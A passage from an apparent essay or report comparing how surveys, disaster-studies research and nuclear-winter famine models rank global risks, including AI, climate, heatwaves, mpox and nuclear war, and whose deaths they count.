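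Respondents may not have been thinking of the same AI failures as Ord, either. The UN's definition covers intended and unintended harm from AI and related technologies, and gives as examples "increasing inequality, bias, conflicts and misinformation issues". Loss of control could fit under unintended harm, but the definition doesn't mention it. Someone in Jakarta who rated AI highly might have been worried about jobs, fake videos or a system nobody could switch off. The definition of weapons of mass destruction has a similar problem, because it describes the weapons without mentioning their use. A respondent who feared nuclear war could have rated weapons, large-scale war or both highly.

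A larger problem is that a seven-point scale can't show how much worse extinction is than other disasters. A respondent might give 7 for likelihood and 6 for severity to a harm that is almost certain to happen and would kill a million people, which multiply to a score of 42. The same respondent might give 2 for likelihood and the maximum of 7 for severity to something they think has a 1 per cent chance of killing all eight billion people, for a score of 14. The first danger scores three times as high, but its expected deaths are about one million, compared with 80 million for the second. A person could therefore agree with Ord about every probability and still put AI low on the UN's list.

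The worldwide ranking also depends on who answered. Every respondent counts equally, so regions that supplied more respondents have more influence. Europe and Northern America is heavily over-represented, with 46.3 per cent of respondents but about 14 per cent of the world's population. Sub-Saharan Africa is slightly over-represented, with 19.7 per cent of respondents and about 15 per cent of the population. Asia is the most under-represented. Central and Southern Asia has roughly a quarter of the world's population but supplied 7.1 per cent of respondents, and Eastern and South-Eastern Asia has almost 30 per cent but supplied 8.1 per cent. Weighting the answers by population might well raise AI's position, since respondents in Eastern and South-Eastern Asia put it in their top ten.

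A second UN survey, of 1,300 people in 155 countries, gives some idea of how stable these rankings are. According to the United Nations, climate inaction remained the most important risk in 2026, and concern about AI and the power it could concentrate rose sharply. The headline of a UN News story carried by allAfrica (2026) put major war first. These rankings can both be true if they refer to different questions. Xinhua's *Fear for major war grows sharply as imminent global risk* (2026) reports that war rose 16 places in imminence (how soon respondents expected it) and that 36 per cent expected it within a year.

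War also made the top ten in three regions in 2024 and in all seven in 2026, according to 吳 (2026), in *聯合國報告：「大規模戰爭」飆升16名成全球最迫切政治風險*, an article for the Taiwanese site Newtalk. Respondents everywhere seem to have reacted to the same news. Disease outbreaks and new pandemics lost more importance than any other risk over those two years, because the COVID-19 pandemic had become a more distant memory, though viruses were no less dangerous. This is a good reason to keep studying dangers that have dropped down the public list, and for a donor not to copy such a list directly.

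### How one panel gave AI three different ranks

The same people can rank AI near the top or near the bottom in a single survey. For *The Global Risks Report 2026* (2026), the World Economic Forum, the Swiss organization that holds the annual meeting in Davos, surveyed 1,302 people from business, universities, governments and other organizations about 33 global risks in August and September 2025. Its sample was less balanced than the UN's. Of the respondents, 56.4 per cent lived in Europe or Northern America and 5.6 per cent, or about 73 people, lived in Sub-Saharan Africa.

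| Respondents | Question | Period | AI's rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Economic Forum's panel | Which risk is most likely to cause a global crisis? | 2026 | 8th of 33 |
| World Economic Forum's panel | How severe would its impact be? | Next two years | 30th of 33 |
| World Economic Forum's panel | How severe would its impact be? | Next ten years | 5th of 33 |
| United Nations' 2024 respondents | How likely and how severe is it? | Until 2050 | 17th of 28 |

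The difference between 8th and 30th comes at least partly from how the Forum counted. For the 2026 question, each respondent picked one risk, and 4 per cent picked AI. For the two-year question, respondents rated every risk from 1 to 7, and the Forum averaged the ratings. If four out of 100 respondents rate AI at 7 and the other 96 rate it at 2, its average is 2.2. Inflation ranks well above AI if all 100 rate it at 4, even if none of them would pick it as the biggest danger. A small group with strong fears can therefore raise a risk's rank on the first question while hardly affecting its rank on the second.

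How far ahead respondents look matters at least as much. AI rose 25 places, more than any other risk, when they looked ten years ahead instead of two. Biodiversity loss rose from 26th to 2nd, while economic conflict between states fell from 1st to 19th. People who disagree about whether AI is a priority may be disagreeing about how far ahead to look. Longtermists look furthest ahead, which helps explain why their lists differ so much from those of a finance minister who faces an election in two years.

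This panel is also evidence against a simple link between wealth and fear of catastrophe. Most of its members lived in rich regions, yet the panel ranked biological, chemical and nuclear weapons 28th over a two-year horizon and 20th over ten years, and infectious diseases 27th and 22nd. The risk field's priorities are unusual even among well-connected professionals in the countries where it is based.

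The low two-year ranking for AI may already be out of date. In Ipsos' *AXA Future Risks Report 2026* (2026), a survey for the French insurer AXA, experts ranked AI as their top concern, ahead of climate change. The UN's respondents also became more concerned about AI that year but still ranked climate inaction first. The two surveys used different samples and questions, so their results don't contradict each other.

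### What executives fear for their own countries

Between March and June 2025, the World Economic Forum's *Executive Opinion Survey* asked more than 11,000 business leaders in 116 economies to choose, from a list of 34 risks, the five most likely to threaten their own country in the next two years. The Forum ranked the risks by how many leaders chose each one.

AI came first in Germany, Kuwait and Viet Nam, which have little in common economically. The table compares these with several other countries.

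| Country | Risk that executives chose most often | AI's rank |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | AI | 1st |
| Kuwait | AI | 1st |
| Viet Nam | AI | 1st |
| Ghana | Unemployment or lack of economic opportunity | 2nd |
| Indonesia | Unemployment or lack of economic opportunity | 3rd |
| United States | Economic downturn | 4th |
| Kenya | Unemployment or lack of economic opportunity | 5th |
| United Kingdom | Economic downturn | Outside the top five |
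| Brazil | Economic downturn | Outside the top five |
| Bangladesh | Crime and illicit economic activity | Outside the top five |

AI made the top five in 20 economies. They are a mix of richer and poorer economies, including five of the eight South-East Asian economies in the survey and four of the six Gulf states, but only three of the 25 in Sub-Saharan Africa and none of the 17 in Latin America. Executives in Ghana ranked AI higher than executives in Britain did, although Britain has several of the institutes that study catastrophic AI risk, so if living near those institutes makes people worry about AI, the effect doesn't extend to British business leaders.

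Executives almost everywhere ranked economic problems highest. Unemployment or a lack of economic opportunity came first in 17 of the 25 Sub-Saharan African economies, including Nigeria, South Africa and Zambia, and executives in many of the same countries put inadequate public services second. Inflation came first in Egypt, Bolivia and Yemen. Executives in rich countries also worried about the economy, and those in the United States, Canada, Australia and Ireland chose an economic downturn more often than any other risk. Executives in rich and poor countries therefore differ partly in which economic problem they rank first.

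The most familiar global catastrophes rarely made an economy's top five risks. Biological, chemical or nuclear weapons did so only in Qatar and Ukraine, and infectious diseases only in Kyrgyzstan and Liberia. Ukraine is at war and Liberia had one of the worst Ebola epidemics in history, so experience may well have influenced these answers. Yet extreme weather made the top five in just 15 economies, and storm-prone Bangladesh and the Philippines were not among them. The UN's respondents put climate inaction in the top ten in every region, but the UN asked about harm to much of humanity by 2050. A business leader in Manila could consider climate change the world's greatest long-term problem and still expect unemployment to do more damage at home by 2027.

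Executives are also a narrow group, and the survey had fewer than 100 of them per economy on average. A garment worker in Dhaka might choose different risks from the factory's owner. Recruitment could also affect the results. The Forum relies on local partners, and the market research company Dynata is its partner for 12 of the economies. AI was among the top five risks in five of those 12, compared with 15 of the other 104. The difference could arise because most of the 12 are rich countries where businesses already use a lot of AI, or because executives who join market research panels differ from other executives.

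Even a perfect survey of this kind wouldn't settle what the risk field should study, because labour ministries and central banks already deal with unemployment and inflation. The results are more useful for choosing which AI failures to study. If executives in Ghana, Indonesia and Rwanda see AI as one of their country's main dangers, researchers could ask them what they expect to go wrong, since their answers could mean anything from lost jobs to systems that escape control.

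### The public

The surveys above leave out almost everyone who would die in a global catastrophe. The Lloyd's Register Foundation, a safety charity in London, has tried to reach ordinary people with its World Risk Poll. In the first round in 2019, Gallup interviewed about 150,000 people in 142 countries. The foundation's *World Risk Poll 2026 Methodology* (2026) accompanies the latest round.

The poll has asked people to name, in their own words, the greatest danger to their safety in daily life. In the earlier rounds, respondents named road accidents and crime far more often than the subjects of catastrophic risk research. This is unsurprising, because few people encounter nuclear weapons or engineered viruses in daily life. An open question also favours dangers that come to mind easily, while the UN and the World Economic Forum gave respondents a list that reminded them of less obvious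 ones.

In 2019 the interviewers also asked whether machines that can think and make decisions would mostly help or mostly harm people in the respondent's country over the next 20 years. Nearly half of respondents in both North America and Latin America expected mostly harm, compared with about one in ten in East Asia. North America is much richer than Latin America, so wealth doesn't explain the pattern. The answers also came three years before ChatGPT made AI part of many people's working lives. An East Asian respondent who was optimistic in 2019 may have been picturing a factory robot, and could answer differently today for reasons unrelated to where they live.

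## Disaster studies and the record of past losses

Disaster studies, the social science of disasters, works mainly from harm that has already occurred. For about fifty years, its researchers have asked why similar storms and earthquakes kill many more people in some places than in others. Their work suggests that priorities could also be set by counting past losses and helping the people most vulnerable to hazards. This approach depends on good records, but records are often worst in the countries with the greatest losses.

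### How a hazard becomes a disaster

The best-known account is the pressure-and-release model, which Piers Blaikie, Terry Cannon, Ian Davis and Ben Wisner set out in *At Risk* (1994) and Wisner and colleagues revised ten years later. In this model, a disaster happens when a hazard, such as an earthquake, meets people who already live in danger for social reasons. The danger builds up in three stages:

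1. Root causes decide who has power, land and money. They may lie far away or long ago, as with a colonial land law.
2. Dynamic pressures, such as debt, war or very rapid urban growth, carry the effects of those causes into particular places.
3. Unsafe conditions are the result. A family with no savings lives in a badly built house on a steep slope, for example, and no ambulance can reach it.

Wisner and colleagues abbreviate the idea as R = H × V, or risk equals hazard times vulnerability, where vulnerability means how easily a hazard harms people. Many researchers treat exposure, the people and assets in the hazard's way, as a separate factor. Vulnerability has no unit, so the equation is mainly a reminder that a hazard does no harm where vulnerability is zero. The "release" comes from working backwards through the stages. Nobody can stop an earthquake, so a government that wants fewer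 deaths has to strengthen houses and then deal with the reasons people live in weak ones.

Four earthquakes within 14 months show how much the social side can matter.

| Earthquake | Magnitude | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Haiti, January 2010 | 7.0 | At least 100,000 |
| Chile, February 2010 | 8.8 | About 525 |
| Canterbury, New Zealand, September 2010 | 7.1 | None directly |
| Christchurch, New Zealand, February 2011 | 6.2 | 185 |

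The Haitian earthquake and the first one in New Zealand had almost the same magnitude, and both struck within about 40 kilometres of a large city. New Zealand had enforced earthquake-resistant building standards for decades. Haiti enforced no building code, and many houses in Port-au-Prince were built of heavy concrete with little steel.

The anthropologist Anthony Oliver-Smith traced Haiti's losses back through centuries, and that history clearly shows the model's three stages. In 1825 France demanded 150 million francs for recognizing Haiti's independence, and Haitians spent generations repaying loans taken out to meet the demand. In the 1980s and 1990s the government cut tariffs on imported rice, which ruined many farmers. People moved to the capital faster than anyone built safe housing for them.

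The comparison is imperfect because the September earthquake struck Canterbury before dawn, when the streets were empty, and far fewer people live in Christchurch than in Port-au-Prince. Five months later a weaker earthquake hit almost directly beneath Christchurch at lunchtime and killed 185 people, so distance and timing clearly matter. But those deaths were about one in 2,000 of the city's residents. In Haiti, even the low estimate of 100,000 deaths is about one in 30 of the roughly 3 million people in the worst-affected area.

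Chile complicates a simple division between North and South. Its earthquake released about 500 times as much energy as Haiti's, although the centre was offshore. Chile was a middle-income country at the time, but it had strict building rules and enforced them. Both a country's wealth and how its government has used that wealth help to explain who dies in earthquakes.

National statistics show the same pattern. *Resilience Pays* (2025), a global assessment by the UN's disaster risk office (UNDRR), reports that disasters killed 1.97 of every 100,000 people a year in the least developed countries between 2014 and 2023, and 2.43 in landlocked developing countries, compared with a world average of 0.79. The least developed countries also suffered 10.4 per cent of reported economic losses, though they had only about 1 per cent of the reporting countries' GDP. These figures come from governments'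 own reports, and governments with few resources tend to miss more deaths and losses, so the real gap may be wider.

### Small disasters

A landslide that kills three people and buries a road will rarely appear in an international database. In 1992 a group of Latin American researchers met in Costa Rica and founded La RED, a network for the social study of disasters. Its first book was titled *Los desastres no son naturales* ("Disasters are not natural"). Two years later the network began a database called DesInventar. Researchers searched newspapers and official reports for losses and entered each one by municipality. According to GFDRR's *Disaster records*, a guide from the World Bank's disaster programme, DesInventar has effectively no entry threshold.

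More than 100 countries have since benefited from databases of this kind, according to UNDRR. La RED is a good example of researchers in the Global South changing what an international body counts. It is also modest evidence that location influences the questions people ask, because researchers who saw small floods ruin the same towns year after year built a tool to record them. Purpose also mattered, since La RED wanted information for local planning, while the main international database began as a tool for emergency managers.

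The UN later used such records to distinguish extensive risk, the losses from frequent small disasters, from intensive risk, the losses from rare large ones. Its 2009 assessment, *Risk and Poverty in a Changing Climate*, examined records from 12 Asian and Latin American countries for 1970 to 2007. In these records, 0.7 per cent of the loss reports accounted for 84 per cent of the deaths and 75 per cent of the destroyed homes.

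Even when researchers count small disasters carefully, a few large ones account for most of the deaths. This supports the risk field's view that rare events deserve special attention, although the large disasters in these records were far smaller than a global catastrophe.

Small disasters matter more when losses other than deaths are counted. They repeatedly damage roads, schools and crops, and the people affected usually pay for the repairs themselves because neither insurers nor foreign donors respond. The UN's 2015 assessment put losses from small, frequent disasters in 85 countries and territories at $94 billion over a decade. A government would miss much of this damage if it counted only deaths, and nearly all of it if it considered only famous disasters.

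### Africa's missing heatwaves

Most comparisons between countries rely on EM-DAT, the Emergency Events Database, which a research centre at the University of Louvain in Belgium started in 1988. Under EM-DAT's *Entry Criteria*, a disaster must meet at least one of these conditions:

- at least ten people died or went missing;
- it injured, made homeless or otherwise affected at least 100 people;
- a government declared an emergency or called for international assistance.

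There are also looser rules for events without figures, mainly older ones, such as "the worst disaster in a country or region".

These thresholds are tiny compared with those in definitions of global catastrophe, but an event is recorded only if staff find a report of it. Delforge, Wathelet and colleagues, who help run the database, explain in *EM-DAT* that staff search news agency stories and reports from reinsurers, aid organizations and UN bodies. The most common source is the news agency AFP. They acknowledge that countries with loss-monitoring systems or a lot of international media coverage are probably better represented. Only about a fifth of entries include a figure for economic damage. The database has always excluded pandemics, so anyone who ranked dangers by its death tolls would leave out COVID-19.

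Heatwave deaths are especially easy to miss, because heat usually kills by making an existing illness worse, and few death certificates mention the heat. Researchers estimate the toll by comparing the number of deaths during a heatwave with the usual number. If 1,000 people die in a week when 800 normally would, the heat probably killed about 200. This calculation is impossible where nobody registers deaths reliably.

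Luke Harrington and Friederike Otto of Oxford measured the resulting gap by searching EM-DAT for heatwaves in sub-Saharan Africa, and they found two in 120 years, as University of Oxford's *Climate concern* (2020) reports. For Europe, the database listed 83 in 40 years, with more than 140,000 deaths and about $12 billion in damage. EM-DAT has no record of a 1992 African heatwave that lasted more than four months during a severe drought. In Carbon Brief's *Why Africa's heatwaves are a forgotten impact of climate change*, Harrington and Otto write that nobody has documented any effects of that heat.

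Lindersson and Messori (2025) point out in *SHEDIS-Temperature* that EM-DAT makes a separate entry for each country, so a heatwave that spans several countries produces several records. The European heatwaves of 2003 and 2007 produced 15 and 11 records in their dataset. If Harrington and Otto's total also counts country records, those two summers could account for almost a third of the 83. But sub-Saharan Africa has about as many countries as Europe, so a regional heatwave there would also produce many entries if anyone recorded it. Counting each heatwave once would reduce the European total but leave the imbalance in place.

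Brimicombe, Di Napoli and colleagues (2021), in *Characteristics of Heatwaves in Africa*, searched academic papers, weather reports and EM-DAT for heatwaves across the continent. They found 39 between 1980 and 2020, only seven of which were in EM-DAT. One of those seven killed 60 people in Nigeria in 2002, and another killed 11 in South Africa in 2016. These are probably the two that Harrington and Otto counted. If so, EM-DAT attributes 71 deaths to heat in sub-Saharan Africa over more than a century.

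EM-DAT may have been right to omit the other 32 heatwaves, because a heatwave with no known victims would not meet its entry rules. Twenty of the 39 affected the Sahara, where few people live, and some may have killed nobody. Brimicombe and colleagues found reports of any effects for only nine of the 39. Only one had a recorded economic cost, a heatwave in Morocco in 2000 that news reports said killed 4 million chickens. Scientists cannot recover unrecorded deaths from the weather data they use to reconstruct past temperatures.

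Better records in rich countries can make the imbalance worse. EM-DAT lists almost 61,800 heat deaths worldwide in 2022, about 48,000 in 2023 and 66,825 in 2024, far more than in earlier years. The Standard's *Climate change fuels disasters but deaths don't add up* reports that Delforge told AFP the increase was partly because data on heat deaths, especially from Europe, became easier to obtain after the pandemic. A reader who didn't know this might conclude that heat is mainly a European problem.

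Records can affect what governments do. France counted about 15,000 excess deaths in August 2003 and introduced a national heat plan the following year. EM-DAT's figures are also used in an index that helps aid organizations compare countries' risks. Delforge and colleagues warn that gaps in the data can distort decisions about aid, but they say nobody has measured how much the database affects local disaster management. Many African governments would struggle to pay for heat plans even with perfect data, so the missing records are probably one of several causes of neglect.

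### When an outbreak becomes an emergency

Mpox, a viral disease formerly called monkeypox, raises a different problem because health officials had known about it for decades. Doctors first identified it in a person in 1970, in what is now the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The World Health Organization (WHO) has twice declared it a "public health emergency of international concern", its highest level of alarm. An outbreak qualifies if it is extraordinary, threatens other countries through its spread, and may need a coordinated response.

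In June 2022, with 3,040 monkeypox cases reported in 47 countries, WHO's expert committee advised against declaring a global public health emergency. A month later there were more than 16,000 cases in 75 countries and five deaths. Health Policy Watch's *WHO Declares Global Public Health Emergency Over Monkeypox Virus Outbreak* (2022) reports that the committee could not agree, with nine members opposing a declaration and six favouring it. WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared an emergency anyway. WHO (2022) gave the main reasons as rapid spread to many countries that had not had cases before and new modes of transmission that scientists did not understand well. WHO rated the risk as high in Europe and moderate everywhere else. Its map of confirmed cases left out several thousand suspected ones in Africa.

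WHO ended this emergency in May 2023 after global cases fell. But reported cases in the Democratic Republic of the Congo rose significantly that year, according to PAHO's *WHO Director-General declares mpox outbreak a public health emergency of international concern* (2024). By August 2024 the country had reported more than 15,600 cases and 537 deaths since January. Tedros then declared a second emergency, citing a new strain in the east of the country, its rapid spread and cases in neighbouring countries. This time the committee was unanimous, according to CIDRAP's *WHO declares global public health emergency for mpox surge in Africa*.

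The two declarations followed similar numbers of cases, but the second outbreak had caused more than 100 times as many deaths. The counts are not fully comparable, because the strains differed and many of the Congolese cases had not been tested in a laboratory. Still, people in the Democratic Republic of the Congo had been dying of mpox for years before either declaration. The committee's chair in 2024, the Nigerian physician Dimie Ogoina, said that mpox "was neglected there, and later caused a global outbreak in 2022".

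The rules explain much of the delay. An emergency "of international concern" requires a threat to other countries, so a disease can kill hundreds of people in one large country without qualifying. The newly affected countries in 2024 were Burundi, Kenya, Rwanda and Uganda, so that year's declaration is evidence against the accusation that WHO acts only when rich countries are in danger. Security Management's *Mpox Outbreak Declared Global Health Emergency* (2024) notes that the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention had declared its first continental emergency the day before WHO's declaration. WHO ended the second international emergency in September 2025.

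Like WHO's rule, the definition of a global catastrophe gives the same number of deaths more weight when they occur in many countries. Spread is a practical warning sign, because an outbreak in several countries can soon reach many more. But by then it may cost more to stop, and a health system that paid more attention to deaths in one poor country might also protect everyone else.

### Who leads disaster research

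In RADIX's *Power, Prestige & Forgotten Values*, a manifesto on a website for radical disaster research, disaster researchers complain that outside experts often lead studies of other people's disasters, take the credit, and "discover" things that residents already knew. They also say that grants follow fashionable terms and donors' foreign policy, while little money goes to research by local people. The signatories want local researchers to lead projects, from the first proposal to the final publication, and outsiders to help only when needed.

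A second text, the accord, turns these principles into questions for researchers to ask before and during a project, such as who decides whether the research is needed, who owns the data and who reads the results. Another question, "Whose disaster is it?", could also apply to global catastrophic risk research. The signatories chose questions because they thought no fixed set of rules would suit every society. This makes the accord flexible but hard to enforce, since researchers can answer every question honestly without changing how they work.

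Eight of the manifesto's 25 main signatories were in Brazil, China, Indonesia, Malawi, the Philippines and South Africa. This was a wider spread than that of the risk field's statement on pluralism, but most of the signatories still worked in rich countries. A field can therefore make vulnerability its central idea and still have many of the inequalities that critics find in research on global catastrophe.

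JC Gaillard, one of the main signatories, takes the criticism further. In *The Invention of Disaster* (2022), he argues that "disaster" and "vulnerability" are themselves Western ideas. Researchers made an important correction in the 1970s when they rejected purely natural explanations, but they then applied their new concepts everywhere, including places whose languages have no equivalent words. People there may regard a flood as part of ordinary life, like debt or illness. The historian Greg Bankoff made a related argument in 2001, that talk of vulnerability portrays much of the world as a dangerous place in need of Western rescue.

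Gaillard's argument doesn't show that vulnerability is unreal, because people without a word for it can still drown for lack of a warning. It is stronger as a reason for caution about remedies. A relocation programme may protect a fishing village from storms but destroy its livelihood, and residents may reasonably prefer to stay and risk the storms. The argument is also a reason not to simply replace the risk field's concepts with those of disaster studies, as if everyone had helped to form them. Gaillard's history needs qualifying, however, because La RED's members, working from Latin America, helped to develop the theory of vulnerability.

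Local leadership is also harder to apply to a global catastrophe. Dhaka's residents know more about its floods than visitors do, but nobody has experienced a nuclear winter. Residents could still say which foods they would eat, whom they would trust and what their neighbours did in the last shortage. A researcher modelling a global famine would need that knowledge as well as a climate model.

### Where the two fields meet

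Hin-Yan Liu, Kristian Lauta and Matthijs Maas brought the language of disaster studies into existential risk research in *Governing Boring Apocalypses* (2018). They argued that the field concentrates too much on hazards, especially single dramatic events such as an asteroid impact. Humanity could also perish through weaknesses in its own institutions and technology, several of which might seem too ordinary to study alone. If so, reducing one dramatic hazard could leave people just as likely to perish in some other way.

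This approach adds most where a hazard would leave many survivors. After a large volcanic eruption, food stocks and cooperation between governments could determine whether millions of people starve. It adds less for an asteroid large enough to kill everyone, or for an AI system that could defeat any defence, because differences in vulnerability would hardly affect the outcome. Liu, Lauta and Maas use "vulnerability" mainly for weaknesses of humanity as a whole, whereas disaster researchers usually use it to explain why some people die and others don't. Borrowing the word therefore does not by itself make the risk field pay more attention to poor countries.

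The UN's disaster risk office and the International Science Council brought the two fields together more directly in a 2023 review. Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues (2023), in *Hazards with Escalation Potential*, started with the two bodies' standard list of 302 hazards, from flash floods to invasive species. They asked experts in groups linked to the UN office which of these could escalate into a global or existential catastrophe, and used 254 responses. The review selected the ten hazards with the highest agreement:

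- volcanic gases and aerosols;
- deadly pandemics, antimicrobial resistance and harmful algal blooms;
- nuclear weapons and nuclear winter, radiation, infrastructure disruption and failures of internet-connected devices;
- international armed conflict and the environmental damage it causes.

Respondents also named climate change and AI, which were missing from the standard list. The review added both as processes that could create or worsen other hazards.

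Selecting hazards by agreement had some odd effects. All 26 people who gave an opinion on international armed conflict thought it could escalate, so it scored 100 per cent. Flash floods scored only 49 per cent, with 38 people saying yes and 39 saying no, even though more people thought floods could escalate than thought war could. The review excluded hazards with fewer than five responses, so five people who all agreed could have put a hazard at the top. The list is therefore better evidence of where experts agree than of how dangerous each hazard is.

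Still, experts from the disaster field chose several of the risk field's usual subjects, which is some evidence that those subjects reflect more than the outlook of a few researchers in Oxford and California. But the two groups were not fully independent. The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, a Swiss organization with close ties to the risk field, funded the survey and the literature review. It also supplied two of the seven authors, and two others, Mani and Sundaram, were from the Cambridge centre. None of the seven listed an institution outside Europe, although the reviewers included the Ugandan geographer Shuaib Lwasa and Omar-Darío Cardona, a Colombian engineer and founding member of La RED.

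Stauffer and colleagues conclude that governments should focus on the hazards most likely to escalate, while most risk assessments favour frequent ones. The same UN office's 2025 report could lead a finance minister to fund different hazards. It attributes more than 95 per cent of direct economic losses over two decades to earthquakes, floods, storms, droughts and heatwaves, none of which is among the ten hazards that Stauffer and colleagues identify as most likely to escalate.

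### What past averages leave out

Researchers who study global catastrophic risk reply that past losses are a poor guide to future ones when losses are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few extreme events account for most of the total. Adding one severe pandemic to a century of ordinary outbreaks, for example, could multiply the average number of deaths many times. In 2020 Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb examined 72 major epidemics over about 2,500 years and found that the deaths had such a heavy tail that the historical average was almost useless for prediction.

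For example, Stauffer and colleagues estimate a one in six chance per century of a volcanic eruption of magnitude 7 or more, large enough to cool the planet and damage harvests. This is about one in 550 a year. At that rate, there is a 93 per cent chance that none would occur in the 38 years since EM-DAT began, and an estimate based only on its records would then put deaths from such eruptions at zero.

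The review also cites estimates that 1 billion to 2.9 billion people would lose part of their food supply. Nobody knows how many would die, but the average annual toll is easy to calculate under different assumptions.

| If one in this many of 1 billion people died | Deaths in the eruption | Average deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10 million | About 18,000 |
| 1 in 10 | 100 million | About 180,000 |

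Governments reported an average of 41,683 disaster deaths a year to the UN between 2015 and 2023. In an average year, this one rare hazard would kill more than four times as many people as all the reported disasters together on the second assumption, but fewer than half as many on the first. Risk researchers are right that a short record can miss the most important event, but that does not mean every rare event matters more than the common ones.

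UNDRR reports that deaths from disasters fell from 1.61 per 100,000 people a year in 2005–2014 to 0.79 in 2014–2023, and credits better warnings and preparation. These surely helped, but part of the fall may be luck. The earlier decade included the earthquakes in Kashmir, Sichuan and Haiti and a cyclone in Myanmar, which together killed about 400,000 people or more, and one bad year could reverse the fall.

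Disaster researchers can answer that the baseline is also too low. In each year from 2022 to 2024, EM-DAT recorded more heat deaths than the UN's average for all disasters, but hardly any of those heat deaths were in Africa. Adding the missing deaths would make ordinary disasters look more important, but they still wouldn't outweigh an event that killed 100 million people unless the undercount were enormous.

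The risk field's reply is weaker where nobody can estimate the chance of the rare event. Geologists can date eruptions over many thousands of years, so a figure such as one in six has some basis. No comparable record exists for engineered pandemics or loss of control over AI, and multiplying a huge death toll by a guessed probability gives a result no more reliable than the guess. The lack of a record is a reason to be cautious about precise rankings, but not to treat the chance as zero.

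Some precautions serve both approaches. A grain reserve in Malawi would help after a local drought and might help after a distant eruption, and a laboratory that detects mpox early could also detect a worse virus. Others, such as a research programme on cooling magma or a drainage ditch in a village that floods every spring, serve only one. For those, the choice depends on how many people the rare event would kill and whether those people live where food and medical care would run out first.

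## Simulations of where people would die in a global catastrophe

Computer models give some idea of where food would run out first in a disaster nobody has lived through. The most detailed models simulate the cold and darkness of a nuclear winter. A small group of researchers, mostly in the United States, has done much of this work. If the risk field's standard scenarios are mainly concerns of rich countries, that should be visible in the models' results.

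### From soot to famine

In 2022 Lili Xia of Rutgers University in New Jersey and nine colleagues estimated how many people would starve after six imaginary nuclear wars. They ran a chain of models, feeding the results of each into the next:

1. They took the amount of soot that each war would send into the stratosphere from earlier studies. Soot can stay there for years because it is above the rain.
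2. A climate model calculated how far the soot would dim the sun and cool the ground. Farmland cooled by up to 1.5°C on average in the smallest war and 14.8°C in the largest.
3. A crop model estimated the harvests. Calories from maize, wheat, rice and soybeans fell by 7 per cent over five years in the smallest war, and by about 90 per cent in the worst years of the largest. A fishery model showed smaller losses at sea, but wild sea fish supply only 0.5 per cent of the world's calories.
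4. The team assumed that all international food trade would stop, leaving each country with what it produced itself.
5. They added up the calories available per person. In the main version, people ate half of the grain that now feeds livestock.
6. They assumed that stored food would run out in the first year. Each country then gave 1,911 kilocalories a day to as many people as it could and nothing to the rest, who died by the end of the second year.

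| War | Weapons | Soot (million tonnes) | Deaths from the explosions | Deaths from famine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India–Pakistan, smallest | 100 | 5 | 27 million | 255 million |
| India–Pakistan, largest | 500 | 47 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| United States and allies against Russia | 4,400 | 150 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

The famine figures are out of 6.7 billion people, the 2010 population of the countries studied, and do not subtract people the bombs had already killed. About 1.2 billion people live in rich countries. Even if all of them starved, about 4 billion of the famine deaths after a US–Russia war would be in other countries, as would a narrow majority of those after the largest India–Pakistan war.

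This is mainly because most people live outside rich countries. Soot cools high northern latitudes the most, so several of the richest countries would lose the largest share of their food.

| Country | Food lost after the largest India–Pakistan war | Food lost after a US–Russia war |
|---|---|---|
| India | 18% | 65% |
| Pakistan | 16% | 84% |
| France | None (11% gain) | 99% |
| United Kingdom | 72% | 94% |
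| United States | 79% | 99% |
| China | 82% | Over 99% |
| Russia | 89% | 99% |
| World | 37% | 77% |

These figures are for the second year and cover only the effects of the changed climate. A war between India and Pakistan would also ruin their cities, roads and ports. France gains food in the smaller war because it keeps the grain it now exports and people eat some of what is now fed to animals.

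Australia and New Zealand do best. Without trade, wheat would supply almost half of Australians' calories, and the model's spring wheat grows about as well in Australia in cooler weather as it did before, or better. Australia's result therefore depends largely on one simulated crop. Xia's team also expected many refugees to arrive from Asia, but the calculation does not include them.

### If exports stop

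The trade assumption has a large effect on which countries starve. Suppose people in one country eat 2,400 kilocalories a day and grow three-quarters of that themselves. If cold weather cuts their harvest by 10 per cent but imports continue, they have 2,220 kilocalories each (1,620 grown and 600 imported), which is enough for everyone. If imports stop, they have only 1,620, enough to keep about 85 per cent of them alive. A country with the same diet that grows 50 per cent more than it eats could lose 30 per cent of its harvest and still have 2,520 kilocalories per person.

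In the same model, stopping trade in 2010 without any war would have left about 5 per cent of people, or roughly 350 million, without food. That is more than the 255 million left without food in the smallest war scenario, where people also eat some of the grain grown for animals. Much of the famine in that scenario could therefore come from the end of trade. Xia's team found that African and Middle Eastern countries would suffer severely without trade.

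At the other extreme, the team calculated that even the largest India–Pakistan war would leave enough food for everyone if countries shared it equally, households wasted none of it, and people ate all the crops now fed to livestock. Similar harvests could therefore lead to 2.5 billion deaths or to none, depending on how people used them.

Neither extreme is likely. In *Food Trade Disruption After Global Catastrophes* (2025), Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues modelled the trade network and found that a sudden loss of sunlight would cut food imports by 50 to 100 per cent in many countries. Jehn also reviewed the research for the United Nations in Existential Crunch's *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system* (2026), written with help from ALLFED. The review cites work showing that continued trade, foreign aid and very fast changes in food production could prevent many, perhaps all, of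 the famine deaths. But Jehn warns that countries could copy one another's export bans, as some did on a much smaller scale in the rice crisis of 2007–2008.

### The dispute over soot

The first step is the most disputed. *Extinction of the human species* compares Xia's results with those of researchers at Los Alamos, an American laboratory that designs nuclear weapons, who predicted in 2018 that fires would produce less soot and spread it less widely. According to Existential Crunch, estimates of how easily modern cities would burn vary so much that some make nuclear winter impossible and others make it certain. Independent researchers have not been able to reproduce the Los Alamos calculations because the data and code are hard to get. The research supporting nuclear winter has a weakness too, since many of its papers rely on the same few climate simulations.

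If Los Alamos is right and there is no famine, far fewer people would die, and most of them would be in the countries at war. A US–Russia war would then come much closer to endangering only rich countries and their main rivals, and an India–Pakistan war would kill mainly Indians and Pakistanis.

The US National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that Congress requested, did not endorse either side. It found that the greatest uncertainties were about the fires and how people would respond, and recommended that several teams run different models on the same scenarios. According to the review, a country is more likely to use about half of its arsenal than all of it. The largest war it proposed for future studies has 2,000 warheads, fewer than half as many as Xia's team assumed.

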